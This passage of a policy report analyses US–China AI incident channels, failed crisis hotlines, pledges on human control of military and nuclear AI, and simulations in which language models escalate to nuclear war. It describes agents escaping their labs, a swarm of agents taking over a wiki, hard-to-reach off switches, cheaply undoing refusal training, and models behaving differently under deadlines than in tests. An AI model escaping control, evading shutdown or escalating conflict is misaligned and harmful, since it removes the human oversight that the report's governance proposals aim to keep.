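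Bessent gave a few more details in a speech in New York on 10 November. The two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), each government would use the channel to warn the other promptly when one of its own models had a serious incident. The channel was still a plan more than six weeks after the summit.

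Defining incidents by whose model is involved could cause problems. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the model was American and the hackers, in Anthropic's judgement, worked for China. Under that definition, Washington would have had to warn Beijing about what was apparently Beijing's own operation. A definition based on who was running the agent would fit such cases better, but it would also require governments to report on their own spies.

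Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In September Trump had been reluctant to add any guardrails for fear of losing the American lead, so accepting even the phrase was a concession. Neither government has specified what the guardrails are. Bessent also reported an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

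### Why both governments might use the channel

Neither government wants criminals, terrorists or uncontrolled software getting into its power stations. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, told Chen that both countries are vulnerable to unmonitored AI agents and called the problem "beyond geopolitical rivalry". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis. Chinese officials are also worried about American labs and have asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models strictly enough.

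The easiest case is an agent that escapes from a company. Suppose a Californian lab loses control of a test agent, which gets into a Chinese hospital network. The US government would have no secret to protect, so it could tell Beijing which lab built the agent, which addresses it is using and how to block it. Chinese engineers could check this information against their own logs, so the warning would be useful even if Beijing distrusted Washington.

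Lim and Kok quote Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who makes much the same argument. Sun says the mechanism "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust" because it starts from shared vulnerabilities. He would add named contacts, emergency procedures and an agreed way of classifying incidents, so that officials could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Sun's colleague Xiao Qian has warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Xiao considers a sweeping US–China framework unrealistic and prefers narrow steps, such as joint or parallel exercises and a shared vocabulary for AI risks.

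Governments can warn each other only about incidents that someone has noticed. The Next Web reports that another swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and ran it for two months before two outside researchers spotted them. In most of the known cases, a company or an outside researcher learned of the problem before any government did. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore regards the warning channel as well within both countries' reach, but notes that it leaves out the private sector. Unless labs have to report such incidents promptly to their own governments, officials will have nothing to pass on.

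### What Chinese scholars want in return

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the fullest set of Chinese terms, from Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai. Cai wants reciprocal exchange on incident reports, model testing and red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Under these terms, China would not join risk-assessment or compliance schemes that Washington had defined alone. Cai would limit the talks to dangerous matters such as cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and loss of control. Cai also warns against using "AI security" as a pretext to restrict open models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers, and wants poorer countries to have a say.

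Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said in October that China and the United States should keep AI under human control and "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

These terms support an incident channel, but measures that require inspection are more difficult. A joint system for monitoring agents would need access to labs' records. Chinese officials would ask who had designed the system and what else it collected, and American officials would ask the same about a Chinese-designed one.

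### A pact against autonomous attacks

In April 2026 Rosen and Kraprayoon proposed a US–China pact against autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure, which would go further than a communication channel that helps after something has gone wrong. The pact would have an advantage over the UN norm on infrastructure, which depends on what a state intended, because it could prohibit the method itself. A government that let an AI agent disrupt a power grid without a human decision would then be in breach even if it had wanted no damage. The pact would also leave spying legal, as the 2015 accord did, so both intelligence services would have to give up less.

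A US–China rule on autonomous hacking would be awkward to draft. Humans stepped in only a few times during the 2025 espionage campaign, and whether that counts as autonomous depends on what they approved. A victim can tell from the speed of the requests in its logs that software was at work, but not whether an officer had authorised the final command.

Agreeing on the scope of a ban would be harder still. A ban on autonomous attacks would permit an agent meant only to map the power grid, even though such an agent can cause a blackout by mistake. Banning agents from infrastructure altogether would prevent that accident, but it would require China to keep them out of operations like Volt Typhoon and the United States to keep them out of whatever it has placed in Chinese networks. Neither has shown any willingness to do so, and neither could verify the other's compliance. The narrower ban on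 attacks still seems worth having, because it would give commanders on both sides a reason to require human approval before an agent disrupts anything.

### Phones that nobody answered

China and the United States already have several direct lines, but these have worked poorly in emergencies. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Calls went unanswered for hours in April 2001, when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan island. In August 2022 China cancelled several sets of military talks in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. On 4 February 2023, just after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence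 chiefs. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for one.

Some of this reflects how China is governed. Officials who answer the phone need to know what the leadership wants them to say, and early in a crisis the leadership may not have decided. Chinese leaders have also withdrawn contact when they are angry, which is when American officials want it most. Many Chinese strategists suspect that reliable hotlines would make American forces bolder near China's coast.

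Calls do sometimes get through. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, called a Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, and told him that none was coming. But no incident had yet occurred, and Milley was calling with good news.

An AI channel may work better than the military lines if both sides first use it for minor incidents, so that the people at each end get to know one another. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the September agreements as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

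The wider rivalry will make routine use of the channel difficult. In early September Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). The same week, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of improperly training their models on the output of American ones, a practice known as distillation. China called the accusation groundless. Washington tightened its chip controls again just before the Shenzhen summit. These disputes directly affect the channel because an honest incident report reveals what a model can do and how its safeguards failed. A rival could learn from the report or use it to argue for more restrictions.

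Beijing may also underestimate its own exposure. The Next Web cites a person familiar with recent talks who found Chinese leaders "overly confident" that the country's internet firewall protects them. The firewall censors what people read and would do little against an AI agent already inside it.

### Calling about the blackout

In the hypothetical Taiwan blackout, the victim's leaders must respond by morning, before the government that sent the agent can find out what the agent did. With a working channel, that government could send a first message within the hour, saying that it did not order the blackout, is investigating, and will be in touch again at a set time.

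A message alone would prove little, but the sender could make it more believable by telling the victim's engineers where the agent was hiding, how to remove it and which other machines it had reached. A government about to start a war would be unlikely to give up access it had spent months acquiring. The disclosure would still leave some doubt, because an attacker might give up one agent and keep others in reserve, but it would give cautious officials in the victim's government an argument for waiting.

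The sender's intelligence service would resist, because it would be confessing to a secret operation and handing over a wartime asset during the crisis for which it had acquired that asset. It might not have told the officials who run the AI channel that the agent existed. The published plans describe those officials as discussing model testing and incidents. Nobody has announced whether a call about a blackout at a military port belongs on the AI channel or on the line that the two militaries are supposed to set up.

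The victim of an attack could call first, and silence from the other side would then be dangerous. If nobody in Beijing has permission to reply, Washington may take the silence for guilt. Beijing could draw the same conclusion if American officials refuse to comment on intelligence matters. An agreed deadline for a first reply would reduce that risk, even if that reply admitted nothing, and would require very little of either side.

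## Pledges to keep humans in control of military AI and nuclear launch

If a rival does not answer the phone, the victim of a cyberattack has to decide alone whether to use force. Several governments have promised that people, not software, will make the most serious of these decisions. The most detailed of these promises are in the U.S. Department of State's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which American diplomats launched in The Hague that February. The declaration is non-binding and describes good practice for armed forces instead of banning weapons.

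### The Political Declaration

Under the February text, states were to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" made this clause broad, because radars, satellites and analysts all inform such a decision. The State Department left the clause out of the revised text it issued that November, which contains no explanation for the change. Most likely, the department wanted signatures from many countries without nuclear weapons, and the clause had little relevance to them.

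The United States pursued the nuclear pledge separately. *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons* reports that Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, spoke to reporters about it in May 2024. He said the United States, Britain and France had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control and would welcome the same from China and Russia.

The November text contains ten measures. Under these measures, armed forces should review their AI systems for compliance with international law, test them for as long as they are in use, and have senior officials oversee the high-stakes ones. Each system should have a clearly defined use, and its operators should understand its limits and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

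Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, counted 47 endorsing states in November 2023. The number had grown to 54 by their first meeting in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China and Russia were not among the 54.

The Declaration's standing under Donald Trump is uncertain. In late 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI. Its *Explanation of vote* praised the Pentagon's ethical principles and its policy on autonomous weapons, and welcomed talks on military AI outside the UN. It did not mention the Declaration, which would have been the obvious example.

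### What the Declaration would require of a cyber agent

The Declaration's norms apply to a system regardless of its function or likely effects, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. They therefore cover an AI agent that a military sends into a rival's network. Lawyers would have to review the agent, a senior official would have to oversee it, and its operators would have to define its task and test it.

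The off switch is the most useful of these measures and probably the hardest to provide. An agent hidden in a foreign power grid has to limit contact with its operators because the traffic could reveal it. An order to stop may therefore arrive late or not at all. Testing is also difficult because nobody can test on the rival's real equipment, and a replica may lack an old controller that would cause an accident in the real grid.

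The measures are also addressed to military organisations, so a civilian intelligence service running the same agent could argue that they do not apply to it. China's civilian intelligence service could fall outside the Declaration even if Beijing signed.

### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also agreed that military AI called for prudence. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

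China's official summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, according to a report in Dawn, but the two governments' accounts differ on hacking. In the American account, Biden raised deep concerns about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. In the Chinese one, Xi said that no evidence supported such claims. Neither country had built the kind of machine the presidents agreed about, whereas American engineers were still removing the disputed intrusions from their networks.

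The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not define "control", and it would let a leader delegate the decision to junior commanders, because they are also human. It does not restrict AI in early-warning systems or in the advice that commanders receive. If an AI system combines radar and satellite data and reports that missiles will land in twelve minutes, a president who retaliates because of that report has complied with the Lima sentence, even though the decision was based mostly on the software's output.

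The statement also leaves both countries free to hack each other's nuclear command systems (NC3) and to use AI agents to do it. The February 2023 American clause would have covered the warning system but not the hacking.

### How the major powers voted and signed

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution that took note of the Lima statement and urged other states to make similar declarations. All five of the nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have affirmed the principle in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. But four of them, the United States, Russia, Britain and France, voted against the resolution, and the fifth, China, abstained, as did India and Pakistan, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*.

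One likely reason is that the resolution went further than Lima. It demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems themselves, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) offers the blunter explanation that nuclear-armed states do not want anyone setting conditions on their arsenals.

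REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The table shows how the three largest military powers responded to the summit documents and to the two UN resolutions of 2025.

| Text | Support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 states | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
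| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | 167 for, 5 against | Against | For | Against |
| UN resolution on AI in NC3, 2025 | 118 for, 9 against | Against | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 40 states | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The United States has changed its position the most. In 2024 it voted for a resolution on military AI that only Russia and North Korea opposed in committee (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). A year later the American delegation said that a similar text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The later resolution's main practical step was three days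 of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. The United States did not attend, and Russia's delegate rejected any binding measures (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

The A Coruña document set modest terms. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command, and states would share information about their oversight only "where consistent with national security". But only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it that day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, blamed a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while rivals move fast. Several delegates also blamed strained relations between Washington and Europe.

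The A Coruña document also left out human control of nuclear use. The Seoul document had included the broad wording about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, and an expert commission set up under REAIM had then recommended a binding agreement on the subject.

### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi may have agreed to a wider pledge when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", meaning AI. According to AsiaOne, he also said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and no "major military operation" should start without a human.

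Bessent's versions differ in scope. A rule for every military decision would cover an AI agent choosing which machine to enter next, while a rule for major operations might not cover cyber espionage. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets with one click would count as involved. Neither government has published a text that would settle these questions, so the understanding rests on what one American official told a television interviewer.

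### Are the pledges worth having?

Supporters of the Lima statement can point out that the two governments needed no treaty, no inspectors and no settlement of their dispute over chips to make it. The statement also gave others wording to reuse, as the General Assembly did a year later. Such pledges also give a country's own forces a standard. An officer who thinks a contractor's new launch software leaves people too little time to think can object by citing the president's promise.

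Sceptics reply that the statement changed nothing, because neither government planned to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. They can also point to the table above, which shows the major powers staying out of texts that might change their behaviour.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and its reasoning also helps in judging these pledges. A private diplomatic assurance is what scholars call cheap talk, because an aggressive government can give it as easily as a restrained one. Rivals have more reason to believe a promise when breaking it would do the government that made it more harm than good. Making the promise in public adds a little credibility, although Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an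 adversary if the country benefited. Promises also weaken when new leaders replace the ones who made them.

By this test, the Lima statement is fairly believable in calm times, when neither government would gain much by automating launch. Automation becomes more tempting when leaders fear losing their ability to retaliate. In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, many of the vulnerable teams delegated or automated launch, so sceptics who think nobody would automate it are probably too confident. A government that hacks its rival's NC3 therefore gives the rival a reason to break the pledge.

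Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting. By then, Congress had adopted a policy statement that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. A law is a stronger signal than a meeting readout because a rival can read it and a new president can't quietly drop it.

Verification is much harder. Patell and Guest argue that a rival would have to be sure that the AI systems it knows about behave as described and that no others exist. Inspectors could watch an officer turn a launch key and still not know whether a second program could send the same order. A model might also change after passing inspection, because anyone with access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo the training that made it refuse certain requests.

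In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. A crew in a bunker apparently kept the final say, so Moscow could have signed the Lima statement while still operating Perimeter. Outsiders learned how the system worked only after the Cold War.

### How language models behaved in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives some idea of what human control might prevent. Payne, a scholar at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each model played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. They publicly announced an intention, then chose an action that could differ from it, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

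At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

None of the three models chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

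Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. In games without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time to the other models. In games with a deadline, it always used them and won three-quarters of the time. A military that had tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it safe.

Payne also built accidents into the games. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Two of the three all-out wars began when an accident pushed an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the top of the scale, while the third began when Gemini deliberately chose all-out war.

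The exact rates deserve little weight because there were only 21 games, newer models have since replaced the three tested, and some instructions encouraged aggression, for example by telling a leader that the opportunity might not come again. Payne had no human players for comparison but cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

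Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. But defence ministries are exploring their use as advisers, and the Lima statement does not cover advice. A president who asks such a model for options might get a list without concessions and never learn that they were left out.

### The pledges and the blackout

In the hypothetical Taiwan blackout, the government that sent its AI agent into the power grid may have broken none of these pledges. A person ordered the intrusion, and a mission to map a network is hardly a major military operation. Nobody decided to cause the blackout, so the victim would have little basis for citing a rule that requires a human decision. The Declaration's off switch would have helped more if the operators had noticed the mistake and could still reach the agent.

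The Lima statement makes it less likely that a machine will launch nuclear weapons in response to the blackout. It doesn't prevent the victim from retaliating with air strikes or with an agent of its own. If both governments meant what Bessent described, the Shenzhen understanding should at least require a human to approve the air strikes.

The victim's leaders would also be reading assessments written with the help of software. If the outage had cut power to a radar station, a warning system might classify it as the start of a nuclear attack. A language model advising the cabinet would have to answer by dawn, and in Payne's games GPT-5.2 became most aggressive under a deadline. A rule requiring human analysts to check such warnings against independent evidence would help. The American clause of 2023 on "informing" nuclear decisions was a step towards such a rule, but no published US–China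 agreement includes it.
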